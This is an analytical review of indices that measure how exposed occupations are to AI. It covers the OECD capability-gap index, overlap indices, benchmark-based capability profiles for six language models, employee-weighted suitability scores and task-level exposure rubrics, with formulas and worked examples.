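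The score also depends on whether surplus ability on one scale can cancel a shortfall on another. Suppose a job requires level 5 in language and level 1 in everything else. AI is two levels short in language but has a combined surplus of 11 levels on the other scales. The formula above ignores surpluses, so the job scores 2. If surpluses counted, it would score −9, and AI would seem more than qualified for a job whose main requirement it can't meet.

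The reported scores suggest that AI capabilities beyond a job's requirements on one scale don't offset gaps on another. According to Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*, billing clerks, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and data entry keyers all score at or near zero. If surpluses did offset gaps, many of these jobs should score well below zero, because they need little skill in handling objects or moving around. This evidence is indirect, and it doesn't show whether the OECD gives some scales more weight than others.

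### Results by occupational group

The table combines the group scores reported by Wealth Professional and by Il Foglio's *In Italia c’è tanta paura per le conseguenze dell’AI ma poco utilizzo* (2026). The two agree on all six scores that both report. Only Wealth Professional gives a figure for production, and only Il Foglio gives figures for arts, management and health.

| Occupational group | Gap index |
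|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Arts, sports and media | 4.2 |
| Management | 5.5 |
| Health practitioners | 5.7 |
| Education | 5.8 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* lists the first four groups in the same order. It adds that the OECD does not present the index as a forecast of automation or job loss, because these also depend on costs, regulation and how firms organise work.

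Il Foglio applied the method to Italian office jobs and counted about 1.8 million workers as exposed in theory, including 800,000 in general administration and 215,000 in accounting. The newspaper added that these people aren't about to be dismissed. Only 16.4% of Italian firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025.

A score of zero for billing clerks means that AI systems together meet the job's requirements on all nine scales, though no single system necessarily does. For example, AI is rated level 2 in problem solving because of symbolic software. If a clerk needs level 2 problem solving, the index shows no gap, but a language model used alone would be about one level short.

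### One level of progress

The OECD's example of a teacher adapting lessons to pupils' needs shows how the gaps add up. The table covers the AI ratings of November 2024 and hypothetical advances of one or two levels on all three scales.

| Scale | Task requires | AI in 2024 | Gap | Gap after one level | Gap after two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
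| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 7 | 4 | 1 |

One level of progress on every scale would reduce the total gap from 7 to 4, but AI would still fall short on all three scales. If only language improved by one level, the total would be 6. Two levels of progress on every scale would reduce the total to 1, but a system might still misjudge why a pupil has stopped trying and adapt the lesson for the wrong reason.

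These requirements are tentative, and an ordinary disagreement between two raters can change the score as much as the breakthrough that each new AI level represents. If a second expert put the social requirement at level 4, for example, the total would fall from 7 to 6, the same as if AI had advanced a level in social interaction.

This task's total of 7 on only three scales is also higher than the average of 5.8 for education occupations on all nine. The two figures are consistent if an occupation's required levels reflect a mixture of hard and easy tasks, since teachers also take attendance and photocopy worksheets. But then an occupation's score can understate how far AI is from doing the most important part of the job.

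For some occupations, one level of progress would change much more. Suppose an accountant's job requires one level more than AI has reached in language, problem solving and metacognition, and AI meets all the job's other requirements. The job scores 3 today and would score 0 after one level of progress on those scales. Similarly, Wealth Professional reports that in the OECD's results, high exposure would spread from clerical work to computing, mathematics, business and finance, and to parts of management and the life sciences, if AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level.

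### What a total can hide

A single shortfall may be enough to keep AI out of a job, even when the job's total score is low. Food preparation scores 2.5, which makes it look more exposed than sales and far more exposed than law. But unloading a dishwasher takes level 4 in manipulation, and robots were only at level 2. If a kitchen porter's job had no other shortfall, its total would be 2, lower than the average for sales, but no robot at level 2 could put the dishes away. The total would be low because the job requires few things beyond AI's level.

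The nine separate gaps are therefore more useful than their sum. The OECD similarly reports that some occupations are exposed mainly to language and reasoning systems, and others to robotics and machine vision. A better chatbot, for example, would not affect the kitchen porter's job. But the separate gaps don't show which requirement is decisive, because that depends on whether someone else can take over the part AI can't do.

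In some indices, a high score on one measure can't make up for a decisive weakness on another. *The atomic structure of work* (2026) uses one from Gao and Huang that rates work activities on technical feasibility, from 0 to 3, and on business risk, from 1 to 5. A high enough risk rules out automation however capable the AI is. This seems right for an activity such as approving a large payment. But the result depends heavily on the risk score, and a single wrong rating can exclude an activity from automation.

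Adding gaps also treats every step as the same size. If AI is three levels short of a warehouse job's requirements in manipulation and two levels short of a receptionist's in social interaction, the warehouse job looks further from AI's reach. The order would reverse if each social step took researchers twice as long as each manipulation step, and the OECD's scales can't be used to tell whether it does. Comparisons are more reliable when one job's gap is at least as large as the other's on every scale. A job with no gaps will rank as most exposed under any choice of weights, but the order of management (5.5), health (5.7) and law (5.8) could easily change.

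The AI ratings add further uncertainty. If the experts had rated language models at level 2 in language instead of barely at level 3, every occupation that needs level 3 or higher would score one point higher under the simple formula. The score for office support could then rise from 0.8 to as much as 1.8, and its lead over production would shrink if few production jobs need that level of language.

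The AI ratings are also old. The new index very probably compares jobs with the AI of November 2024, so some of the progress in the OECD's one-level scenario may already have happened in cognitive work. But the index should be easy to update, because new AI ratings can replace the old ones without anyone rating 900 occupations again.

### Earlier indices of overlap

The best-known forerunner works differently. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published their AI Occupational Exposure index in 2021, and Lewandowski and colleagues later adapted it for 53 countries. In slides from a webinar, Seamans (2024) describes how it links ten AI applications, such as image recognition and translation, to O*NET's 52 abilities and then to about 800 occupations. Crowd workers judged whether each application was related to each ability. If x_ij is the strength of the link between application i and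 ability j, the exposure of the ability is

A_j = x_1j + x_2j + … + x_10j.

An occupation's exposure is the average over its abilities, weighted by O*NET's ratings:

E = (w_1·A_1 + … + w_52·A_52) / (w_1 + … + w_52),

where w_j is the importance of ability j to the occupation multiplied by the level required.

One check on the index compared the answers of respondents with graduate degrees, or with a background in computer science or engineering, with those of the whole sample. Another compared the index's scores with the AI skills mentioned in job advertisements. The agreement between groups shows that the links didn't come only from uninformed respondents, but it doesn't show that the links were right. The advertisements are also an imperfect check, because one that mentions AI skills may be for someone who builds AI systems, not for someone whose work AI can do.

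Songül Tolan and colleagues, also in 2021, replaced the ten applications with 328 AI benchmarks and added a layer of tasks. They linked the benchmarks to 14 cognitive abilities, the abilities to 59 kinds of task, and the tasks to occupations. In simplified form, the AI activity related to ability j is

P_j = l_j1·r_1 + l_j2·r_2 + … + l_j328·r_328,

where r_b is the amount of research activity on benchmark b and l_jb is its link to the ability. If v_j is how much an occupation's tasks draw on ability j, the occupation's exposure is

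v_1·P_1 + v_2·P_2 + … + v_14·P_14.

The r_b values measure how actively researchers work on a benchmark, not how well AI performs on it. The two can differ because a hard problem may attract hundreds of papers before anyone makes much progress, and interest usually drops once a benchmark is saturated.

*Becoming The Man Without Qualities?* (Molinari and Strozzi, 2026) measures AI progress, based on gains in benchmark performance, separately from scientific and public attention to AI. Using O*NET data for 2011–2025, it also finds that within occupations, greater exposure to AI was associated with higher required proficiency in some capabilities. If AI is raising those requirements, a gap index that holds them fixed will overstate how fast AI is catching up.

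### Overlap and distance

The index of Felten and colleagues uses a job's required level of an ability as part of a weight, whereas the OECD's index uses it as a threshold. As a result, the two indices can rank the same jobs in opposite orders. The next table shows three invented jobs that require only language and manipulation. To calculate overlap, I gave language an exposure of 0.9 and manipulation 0.1, and used the required levels as weights. To calculate distance, I assumed that AI is at level 3 in language and level 2 in manipulation.

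| Job | Language required | Manipulation required | Overlap | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 5 | 1 | 0.77 | 2 |
| Clerk | 3 | 1 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Kitchen worker | 2 | 3 | 0.42 | 1 |

The lawyer is the most exposed when exposure is measured by overlap, but the least exposed when it is measured by distance. A job that demands more language skill has a larger share of its requirements in an area where AI is active, which raises the overlap. AI must also meet a higher standard to do that job, which increases the distance between the job's requirements and AI's capabilities.

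Actual results show the same reversal. CIOtrends' *AI přepisuje požadavky na dovednosti. Nabídka odborníků zatím nestíhá* summarises another OECD report, in which IT professionals, managers and chief executives are among the most exposed and food preparation workers among the least. In the gap index, food preparation is the third most exposed of the reported groups and chief executives are among the best protected. The same report covers a separate analysis of automation risk, based on expert ratings of about a hundred skills, in which risk was lowest in management and in community and social services. These results are closer to the gap index.

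The International Labour Organization's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) contrasts older measures of computerisation, which pointed to lower-paid workers in routine jobs, with recent indices based on AI capabilities, which give higher scores to analytical, administrative and managerial work. The OECD's gap index also starts from AI capabilities, but its results for managers look more like those of the older measures. The way an index combines its ratings can therefore affect its results as much as how recent the ratings are.

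Adjusting for practical barriers can also change an occupation's rank considerably. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) lowers a job's score if the work requires physical presence or dealing with people. Postal service clerks rank 64th for exposure in the index of Felten and colleagues but 159th after these deductions.

The two approaches answer different questions. Overlap is a reasonable guide to where people will find uses for AI, but a lawyer may use AI all day without being replaceable by it. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) points out that the index of Felten and colleagues does not distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. The index is useful for studying the effects of ChatGPT because it dates from before ChatGPT's release, so nobody could have fitted it to what happened afterwards. But because it is fixed, it is nearly useless for tracking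 AI's progress since then. Distance is the better measure of whether AI has reached the level a job needs, provided the levels are sound.

### Testing language models skill by skill

The levels would be more convincing if they came from tests. Jadhav and Danve (2026), in *The AI Skills Shift*, tested four language models on all 35 skills in O*NET's list. They wrote 263 text tasks at three levels of difficulty. In the negotiation tasks, for example, a model had to work out a strategy for dealing with several parties. Each answer could earn up to 3 points for completeness, 3 for depth, 2 for reasoning and 2 as a bonus related to difficulty. A skill's score is the models' average on its tasks, converted to a scale of 0 to 100:

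SAFI = 100 × (average points per answer) / 10,

where SAFI stands for Skill Automation Feasibility Index.

Mathematics scored highest, at 73.2, followed by programming at 71.8, both well ahead of the next skill at 61.7. Active listening scored lowest, at 42.2, just below reading comprehension at 45.5. Jadhav and Danve conclude that the models are strong in structured reasoning but weak in the communication skills that the labour market values most.

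The scoring method can't support that conclusion. A program awarded the points for surface features such as length, structure and words associated with reasoning, without checking whether answers were correct. A short, correct answer to a reading question could therefore score less than a long, wrong one. The program also gave extra credit for calculations in the mathematics tasks and for working code in the programming tasks, the two skills that scored far above the others.

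The models' average scores rose with difficulty, from 53.2 on easy tasks to 59.0 on medium ones and 61.0 on hard ones. Jadhav and Danve acknowledge that the scoring produced this pattern, because harder tasks draw longer answers. Unlike ADeLe's success rates, a score that rises with difficulty can't be converted into an ability level.

Jadhav and Danve also report that the skills most important in jobs where people use AI heavily tend to be those on which the models score worst. The correlation is −0.20 across 35 skills, and one at least this strong would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The four models' overall scores differ by only 3.6 points, which Jadhav and Danve take as a sign that today's leading models have similar skills, but the scores may be close just because all four write answers of similar length. None of the four, which included Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash,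 was among the strongest models when the study appeared in April 2026.

Some skills, such as operation and control (running machinery), don't suit a text test because a model can only describe what it would do. Some technical skills also had only three tasks, so one unusual question could shift their scores considerably.

The design is still worth building on because it covers every skill in a standard list, including many that ordinary benchmarks ignore, and because Jadhav and Danve have published all the tasks and the 1,052 answers. Other researchers could grade those answers for correctness, then give the same tasks to workers in jobs for which O*NET already lists the required level of each skill. If bookkeepers and billing clerks typically got 80% of the reading tasks right and a model got 60%, the gap would be based on the measured performance of both the workers and the model.

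## Matching a particular AI system to a particular work activity

The OECD's gap index treats the best AI systems of every type as one worker. An employer, however, has to choose between individual products, often for only part of a job, such as checking invoices. Prunty and colleagues developed a method for making this choice. They estimate each system's capabilities from its answers to test questions, ask employees which capabilities their work depends on, and combine the two into a suitability score for each system and activity.

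### A test of basic capabilities

The method starts with 18 capabilities that employers can usually assume an adult has. They include planning, language, several kinds of memory, theory of mind (working out what others believe and want) and object permanence (knowing that things still exist when they are out of sight).

Prunty and colleagues took their questions from 22 existing benchmarks, including medical exams, planning puzzles and stories in which the reader must keep track of what each character knows. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, used rubrics modelled on ADeLe's to grade how much of each capability every question demands, from 0 to 5. This left 19,535 questions with valid grades.

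Prunty and colleagues dropped two capabilities because the two graders disagreed so much about them. The rank correlation between their grades was 0.09 for attention and inhibitory control, and −0.03 for prospective memory, which is remembering to do what one had planned. For the other 16 capabilities, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. The paper also reports that the graders were within one level of each other on at least 74% of questions for each of these 16 capabilities. This is weak evidence of agreement, because the figures for the two dropped capabilities were 79% and 82%. When most grades fall on two or three neighbouring levels, graders can be close without agreeing on which questions are harder.

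The researchers then merged the 16 capabilities into eight dimensions.

| Dimension | Capabilities it combines | Questions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Information integration and control | Working memory, cognitive flexibility, metacognition, pattern recognition | 100% |
| Language | – | 100% |
| Semantic memory (facts) | – | 99% |
| Action planning and simulation | Planning, procedural memory, mental simulation, spatial reasoning | 94% |
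| Instrumental reasoning | Causal reasoning, seeing what things can be used for | 92% |
| Episodic memory (events) | – | 50% |
| Social cognition | Theory of mind, empathy | 42% |
| Object permanence | – | 36% |

Some dimensions combine quite different capabilities because the same questions tend to require them together. For example, pattern recognition and metacognition share a dimension, so a system that spots patterns well but can't judge its own mistakes may get too high a score for metacognition.

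### From answers to a profile

The pattern of a system's successes and failures across tasks can show which capability it lacks. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a simulated agent that has to reach a reward hidden behind a wall. If the agent fails, it may lack object permanence, memory or navigation skills. If it does well on other tasks that demand hard memory and navigation, the most likely explanation is that it lacks object permanence.

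Prunty and colleagues use the statistical model from that study, a relative of the item-response models behind many educational tests. Such models relate the chance of a correct answer to the difference between a person's ability and a question's difficulty. Let θ_k be a system's capability on dimension k, c_k its natural logarithm, and d_k the level that a question demands. The system's margin on that dimension is

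m_k = c_k − d_k.

A positive margin means the system has more of the capability than the question needs. The calculation leaves out dimensions that the question doesn't need. Because c_k is a logarithm, each extra demand level requires about 2.7 times as much capability θ_k.

The model pools the margins into a single number M, and the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + M))),

where α, the intercept, is a constant that raises or lowers the chance of success on every question. The simplest way to pool K margins is to average them:

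M = (m_1 + m_2 + … + m_K) / K.

Averaging makes the capabilities compensatory, which means that a strength in one can offset a weakness in another. At the other extreme, M is the smallest margin, so the weakest capability is a bottleneck and strengths elsewhere don't help. The researchers use a formula called a soft minimum, which covers the range between these extremes:

M = −(1/τ) × ln[(e^(−τ·m_1) + … + e^(−τ·m_K)) / K].

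A negative margin makes its term in the sum large, so weak capabilities count for more than strong ones. The parameter τ controls how much more. The result approaches the average margin as τ approaches 0, and the minimum margin as τ grows.

Suppose a question needs five capabilities, and a system exceeds the demand by three levels on four of them but falls one level short on the fifth. The following results use α = 0.

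| Pooling rule | Pooled margin M | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.20 | 90% |
| Soft minimum, τ = 1 | 0.54 | 63% |
| Soft minimum, τ = 2 | −0.20 | 45% |
| Weakest link | −1.00 | 27% |

The researchers know the demands of the questions and the system's answers but not its capabilities, so they infer the capabilities from the other two. A computer searches for the capability profiles that would best explain the system's right and wrong answers, starting from the assumption that each c_k is probably around 3. This produces a range of plausible values for each dimension, which is wider where the questions provide less evidence.

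### Choosing a pooling rule

Nobody knows the true capabilities of a real AI system, so Prunty and colleagues first tried the method on 20 synthetic agents, each a set of invented capability levels. They simulated each agent's answers to the questions and checked whether the method could recover the original levels. With averaging, the correlation between true and estimated levels had a mean of 0.79 across the eight dimensions and a low of 0.61. With τ at 1, the mean was 0.84 and the low was 0.76. Raising τ to 2 increased the mean to 0.85 but reduced the low to 0.72, so they chose a τ of 1.

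The test also exposed a problem with giving each agent its own intercept. If all of an agent's capabilities rise by one and its intercept falls by one, the predictions stay the same. With separate intercepts, the method recovered the shape of the profiles well but not their overall height, for which the correlation was 0.12. Using a single intercept for all agents raised that correlation to 0.98.

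The shared intercept makes progress harder to track because it sets each system's overall level relative to the others in the group, and adding a new system can shift that reference point. Scores from this year's group are therefore not comparable with scores from next year's unless someone analyses both groups together.

The simulation used the same formula to generate the answers and to analyse them, so it shows that the method works if capabilities combine as the formula assumes, but not that they do. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this and leave testing on real tasks to future work.

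*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from real answers. It tested 11 open-weight LLMs, whose parameters anyone can download, on 1,040 planning problems and compared several statistical models of the results. A model with two abilities that could offset each other correctly predicted 84.7% of the answers withheld from the analysis, no more than a model with a single ability. A bottleneck model, which multiplied a separate chance of success for each ability so that weakness in either one limited the result, predicted 86.1%. It also did best on two standard measures that penalise extra complexity.

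The first ability is working out whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The second is working out which situations are reachable and which steps every route must include. Larger models were better at the first but hardly any better at the second. When Huang and colleagues gave one model a complete list of the reachable situations, its accuracy on questions about reachability rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, its accuracy fell to 35.4%.

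These results support a rule closer to the weakest link than to the average, at least for planning puzzles, but the gain in prediction is small and the largest model had only 27 billion parameters. The results also suggest that one weak ability within a single capability can limit performance. Both abilities would count as planning in the Cambridge list, which then merges planning with three other capabilities.

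Using the wrong rule matters most when a profile is uneven. *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) gives the example of the equation x/5 + 3/10 = 2x, which a pupil can solve only by knowing about both fractions and equations. Earlier research had found that an additive model gives similar results to a bottleneck model on average, even when pupils need both skills. But when a pupil is strong in one skill and weak in the other, the additive model substantially underestimates the stronger skill. Tamano and colleagues explain why, and also find that the model slightly overestimates the skills of pupils who are about average in both.

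AI systems tend to have uneven profiles, so the same error could make a system with wide knowledge and poor planning seem less knowledgeable than it is. A τ of 1 probably reduces this risk, but a direct test would be better. The researchers already have six AI systems' answers to more than 19,000 questions, so they could withhold some answers, as Huang and colleagues did, and see which value of τ best predicts them.

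### Six AI systems

The table shows the estimated levels c_k for three Google and three OpenAI systems, with their overall accuracy in the last row.

| Dimension | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | o4-mini | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory | 6.3 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| Social cognition | 4.8 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Language | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
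| Integration and control | 4.9 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Episodic memory | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Action planning | 4.3 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.3 | −0.5 |
| Object permanence | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.6 |
| Correct answers | 73% | 68% | 62% | 49% | 56% | 45% |

Prunty and colleagues conclude that the six profiles have a very similar shape, with high levels for facts, language and social understanding, and low levels for planning and reasoning about objects. The two Gemini 3 models stand out for their ability to integrate information, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is also well ahead in planning.

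The averages support this conclusion, but some individual results are odd. GPT-5-nano answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o-mini, yet its language level is 2.2 and GPT-4o-mini's is 4.9. Almost all the questions (97%) require language at only level 1 or 2, so they provide little evidence about higher levels. The method recovered the synthetic agents' language levels well, so this result may indicate that real systems don't combine their capabilities as the model assumes.

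The lack of hard questions affects the other dimensions too. No question reaches level 5 on any of the eight, and at most 7% of the questions that need a given dimension reach level 4. The six systems average 5.6 for semantic memory and 0.3 for object permanence, a gap of 5.3 levels, which is wider than the whole rubric. At least one of these averages must therefore lie outside the range the questions tested, whatever the intercept is. The order of the dimensions may well be right, but the size of the gap comes partly from the assumed formula.

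The questions are also mostly text, and few involve images, long plans or the use of tools. The tests covered the models alone, although companies often deploy them with extra software that can make up for a weakness. For example, a program can keep a list of open orders and add back any that have dropped out of the conversation. The profiles may therefore understate what a complete product can do. They also don't cover any system from Anthropic or anything as recent as GPT-6 Astra.

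### What employees say their work needs

For the other half of the comparison, Prunty and colleagues collected 539 questionnaires, partly through companies and partly online, and kept 410 after quality checks. The respondents worked in six job domains: warehouses and logistics; manufacture, maintenance and repair (the smallest group, with 33 people); numerical work, data and programming; administration and planning (the largest, with 139); customer service, marketing and human resources; and hospitality, sales and client care.

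Each person chose the five activities that mattered most in their job from a list of 18, such as checking, researching, managing people and using physical tools. They ranked the five and estimated how many hours a week they spent on each. After learning about the 18 capabilities and taking a short quiz on them, they designed a "robot helper" for each activity by picking the five capabilities it would need most and dividing 100 points among them. The researchers averaged each capability's points for each activity, counting an unselected capability as zero.

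Problem solving and decision making ranked at or near the top in every domain. The importance of some other activities varied more by job. For example, building rapport mattered most in hospitality, sales and client care, and using tools mattered most in manufacture, maintenance and repair.

The capabilities varied less. Planning, semantic memory, working memory, language and procedural memory (remembering how to do learned tasks) received the most points for nearly every activity in all six domains. Theory of mind and empathy received extra weight in hospitality, sales and client care, and spatial reasoning did in warehouse work.

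Employees recruited through companies and online gave similar answers. For a typical activity, the correlation between the two groups' capability weights was 0.80, although it was only 0.23 for coding, which few respondents had chosen. But both groups could agree and still be wrong about what their work requires, because people rarely notice the capabilities they use automatically. Few respondents chose object permanence, spatial reasoning or metacognition, and Prunty and colleagues suspect that these are hard to notice in oneself rather than unimportant. The limit of five capabilities per activity makes such omissions more likely.

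This is a serious problem for judging AI, because object permanence has the lowest level in four of the six profiles. A warehouse worker who never thinks about whether a box still exists behind a closed door will give object permanence no points, so the suitability score will leave out one of the systems' greatest weaknesses.

### Combining the profile with the weights

To score a system for an activity, Prunty and colleagues turn the employees' points into weights w_k that add up to 1. Each capability in a merged dimension gets that dimension's estimated level. The suitability score is then a weighted power mean of the capabilities:

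S = (w_1·θ_1^p + w_2·θ_2^p + … + w_K·θ_K^p)^(1/p).

The exponent p determines how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, θ_1^w_1 × θ_2^w_2 × … × θ_K^w_K, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest capability.

Suppose an activity needs two capabilities with equal weight. System A has capabilities of 8 and 2, and System B has 4.5 in both.

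| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| p = 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Minimum | 2.0 | 4.5 |

System A scores higher under the arithmetic mean, the two tie at p = 0.5, and System B leads by a growing margin as p falls below 0.5. The ranking also depends on the weights. Under the geometric mean, System A would score higher if its stronger capability had more than about 59% of the weight.

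The choice of p depends on the work, so it can't be determined from data about the systems. If a person checks every result, a system's strengths may make it useful despite a weakness. If nobody checks the results, a lower p is safer.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one. On the ten-domain AGI scores, this gives GPT-5 24%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 58% in the version of the scores he used. GPT-5 has a zero for memory storage, which would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces it with a tiny positive number, apparently a millionth of full marks. That gives a geometric mean of 16%. With a floor of 1% instead, it would be about 39%, so the combined score depends heavily on the replacement value, which was not measured.

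The Cambridge scale has no zeros, since θ_k is always positive. Prunty and colleagues use the geometric mean as a neutral default, which they describe as allowing modest compensation. On the scale of levels, however, it is a plain average:

ln S = w_1·c_1 + w_2·c_2 + … + w_K·c_K.

With equal weights, a system can therefore be two levels higher on one capability and two levels lower on another and still get the same score. This is more forgiving than the soft minimum, which the researchers used to estimate the capabilities. They defend the difference by treating τ as part of the measurement and p as the user's choice. But if a weak capability limits performance on test questions, it will probably limit performance at work too, so a lower default for p seems more consistent.

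### The suitability scores

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for all 18 activities, with scores of about 4.1 to 4.6 on the logarithmic scale. Gemini 3 Flash was always second, at 3.3 to 4.1, and the other four systems had overlapping scores between 1.7 and 3.4. The order changed little across activities because the employees weighted the capabilities similarly for nearly all of them. Social activities were the main exception. For example, GPT-4o-mini rose to third for building rapport, where language and social understanding had more weight.

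Administrative record keeping had the highest average score across the six systems (3.47), followed by researching (3.31). Long-term planning (2.50) and using physical tools (2.43) had the lowest. Each average has a margin of error of a little over 0.2, so the highest and lowest scores clearly differ, but many of those in between don't clearly differ from one another.

The researchers also multiply suitability by each activity's importance to show where AI might be most useful. Researching ranks first, followed by administration and data analysis. Problem solving matters most to employees but ranks eleventh, because the systems are less suited to it. A company can repeat the analysis with its own staff. At one company with 35 usable responses, communicating and researching were the clearest opportunities.

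To see how far the results depend on the choice of p, Prunty and colleagues varied it from −2 to 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first for 17 of the 18 activities, losing its place only in administration at p = 2. Of the 15 possible pairs among the six systems, about 12 on average kept the same order throughout. Uncertainty in the capabilities and the weights matters more. When the researchers allowed for it, even with p fixed at 0, the two systems differed clearly in only about six of the 15 pairs.

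The choice of the best system is therefore fairly safe, at least among these six. But this check covers only how the systems rank for each activity. A company that has already bought one system wants to know which activities to give it first, and the published tests don't show how much the order of activities depends on p.

### Importance without a required level

The main limitation, as Prunty and colleagues acknowledge, is that the score ignores the level of capability an activity needs. If employees weighted capabilities the same way for taking phone messages and interpreting in a courtroom, a system would get the same score for both, even if it could take messages perfectly and would be dangerous in court. A low score means only that the activity relies on capabilities in which the system is relatively weak.

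The scores can therefore help to compare systems for one activity, but they are much weaker evidence about which activities AI can do. For example, among employees in customer service, marketing and human resources, using physical tools has the highest AI suitability of any activity, at 3.76, although none of the six systems can physically handle tools. The questionnaire asked only about mental capabilities, and probably few people in these jobs had chosen this activity.

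Coding raises a different difficulty. It ranks eleventh of the 18 activities, behind listening and building rapport. Human programmers rely on planning and procedural memory, but Prunty and colleagues point out that AI systems often succeed at coding by matching statistical patterns. Judging a system by what the work demands of a person may therefore underrate one that does the work another way. Adding required levels wouldn't solve this, and the researchers say only results from actual use can show where systems are underrated.

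Prunty and colleagues present the scores as a way to choose what to try in a pilot, much as an aptitude test helps an employer shortlist applicants who will still have a probationary period. The scores seem good enough for that purpose. To predict success, someone would have to grade work activities by the level of each capability they require, using the same rubrics as for the test questions. The OECD's index has required levels for occupations but compares them with expert ratings of AI, whereas the Cambridge method has test results for AI but no required levels. If required levels and test results were on the same scale, an employer could calculate how far a system exceeds or falls short of the requirement for each capability before starting a pilot.

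## Judging job tasks one at a time

Comparing AI's capabilities with a job's requirements takes two sets of estimates, and an error in either distorts the result. A more direct method is to go through the tasks O*NET lists for a job and judge whether AI can do each one or speed it up. Some researchers have raters judge this from the task descriptions, and others infer it from records of what people use AI for.

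### The Eloundou rubric

The best-known rubric for raters comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). A task is exposed if access to a large language model would at least halve the time a person needs for it, with no loss of quality that the recipient would notice or care about. Raters label a task E1 if a model in an ordinary chat window could save that much time, E2 if only software built on the model could, and E0 otherwise, including when the model would do the task worse than a person.

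Eloundou and colleagues concede that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because raters could apply it easily, and set it high because they expected actual time savings to be smaller than the estimates.

The human raters were the researchers themselves and people who had reviewed GPT models' answers for OpenAI, so they knew the technology better than the jobs. They mostly rated O*NET's detailed work activities, often without knowing which occupation an activity belonged to. The occupation can matter a lot, because an activity like "Execute sales or other financial transactions" applies both to a casino cashier who cashes checks at a counter and to an online merchant who emails a confirmation. An early version of GPT-4 also rated all 19,265 tasks, and it was given the occupation for each one.

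People and GPT-4 agreed on whether to label a task E1 for 81% of tasks. But each gave that label to only about 15% of tasks, and two raters assigning it at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. Their agreement exceeded chance by much more on the broader question of whether a task was exposed at all, with or without extra software, where they agreed on 82% of tasks and chance would produce about 50%.

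### Scoring an occupation with ten tasks

If E1 and E2 are the shares of an occupation's tasks with those labels, Eloundou and colleagues calculate three scores:

α = E1, β = E1 + 0.5 × E2, ζ = E1 + E2.

Core tasks count twice as much as supplemental ones. The next table applies the rubric to a clerk's job; both the job and the labels are invented. The last column shows how people use AI for each task, which a later calculation uses.

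| Task | Type | Label | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer customers' emails | Core | E1 | Automated |
| Draft payment reminders | Core | E1 | Assists a person |
| Prepare invoices from orders | Core | E2 | None |
| Match payments to invoices | Core | E2 | None |
| Resolve discrepancies in records | Core | E2 | Assists a person |
| Phone customers about disputed bills | Core | E0 | None |
| Write a monthly summary | Supplemental | E1 | Assists a person |
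| Enter data from paper forms | Supplemental | E2 | None |
| Sort the post | Supplemental | E0 | None |
| Train new clerks | Supplemental | E0 | None |

Each of the six core tasks has a weight of 2 and each of the four supplemental tasks a weight of 1, for a total of 16. The E1 tasks account for 5 of the 16 and the E2 tasks for 7. So α is 5/16, or 31%, β is 8.5/16, or 53%, and ζ is 12/16, or 75%.

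None of these figures is the share of working time AI would save. If all ten tasks took equally long and AI exactly halved the time for each exposed one, the clerk would save 15% of the week with a chatbot alone and 35% with a chatbot and the extra software.

A single label can also move a job across a cut-off. If another rater decided that AI doesn't help with discrepancies, β would fall to 47%, and the clerk would no longer be among the workers with more than half of their tasks exposed. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 19% of American workers were in that group, and that about 80% were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed.

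The human raters' β scores were highest for survey researchers, at 84%, followed by writers and by interpreters and translators. GPT-4's β scores were highest for mathematicians, at 100%. The choice of score matters even more than the choice of rater, because α covers the chatbots of early 2023, while β and ζ also include software that the raters had to imagine.

### Microsoft's applicability score

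Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, started instead from what people do with a chatbot. They analysed about 200,000 anonymised American conversations with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. Half were a random sample, and the rest came from conversations in which the user had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

They matched the conversations to 332 O*NET work activities, which are broader than O*NET's detailed work activities. They also separated the user's goal from the AI's action. If a user asks for help with a faulty computer, for example, the user's goal is to resolve a computer problem, and the AI's action is to advise someone on technology.

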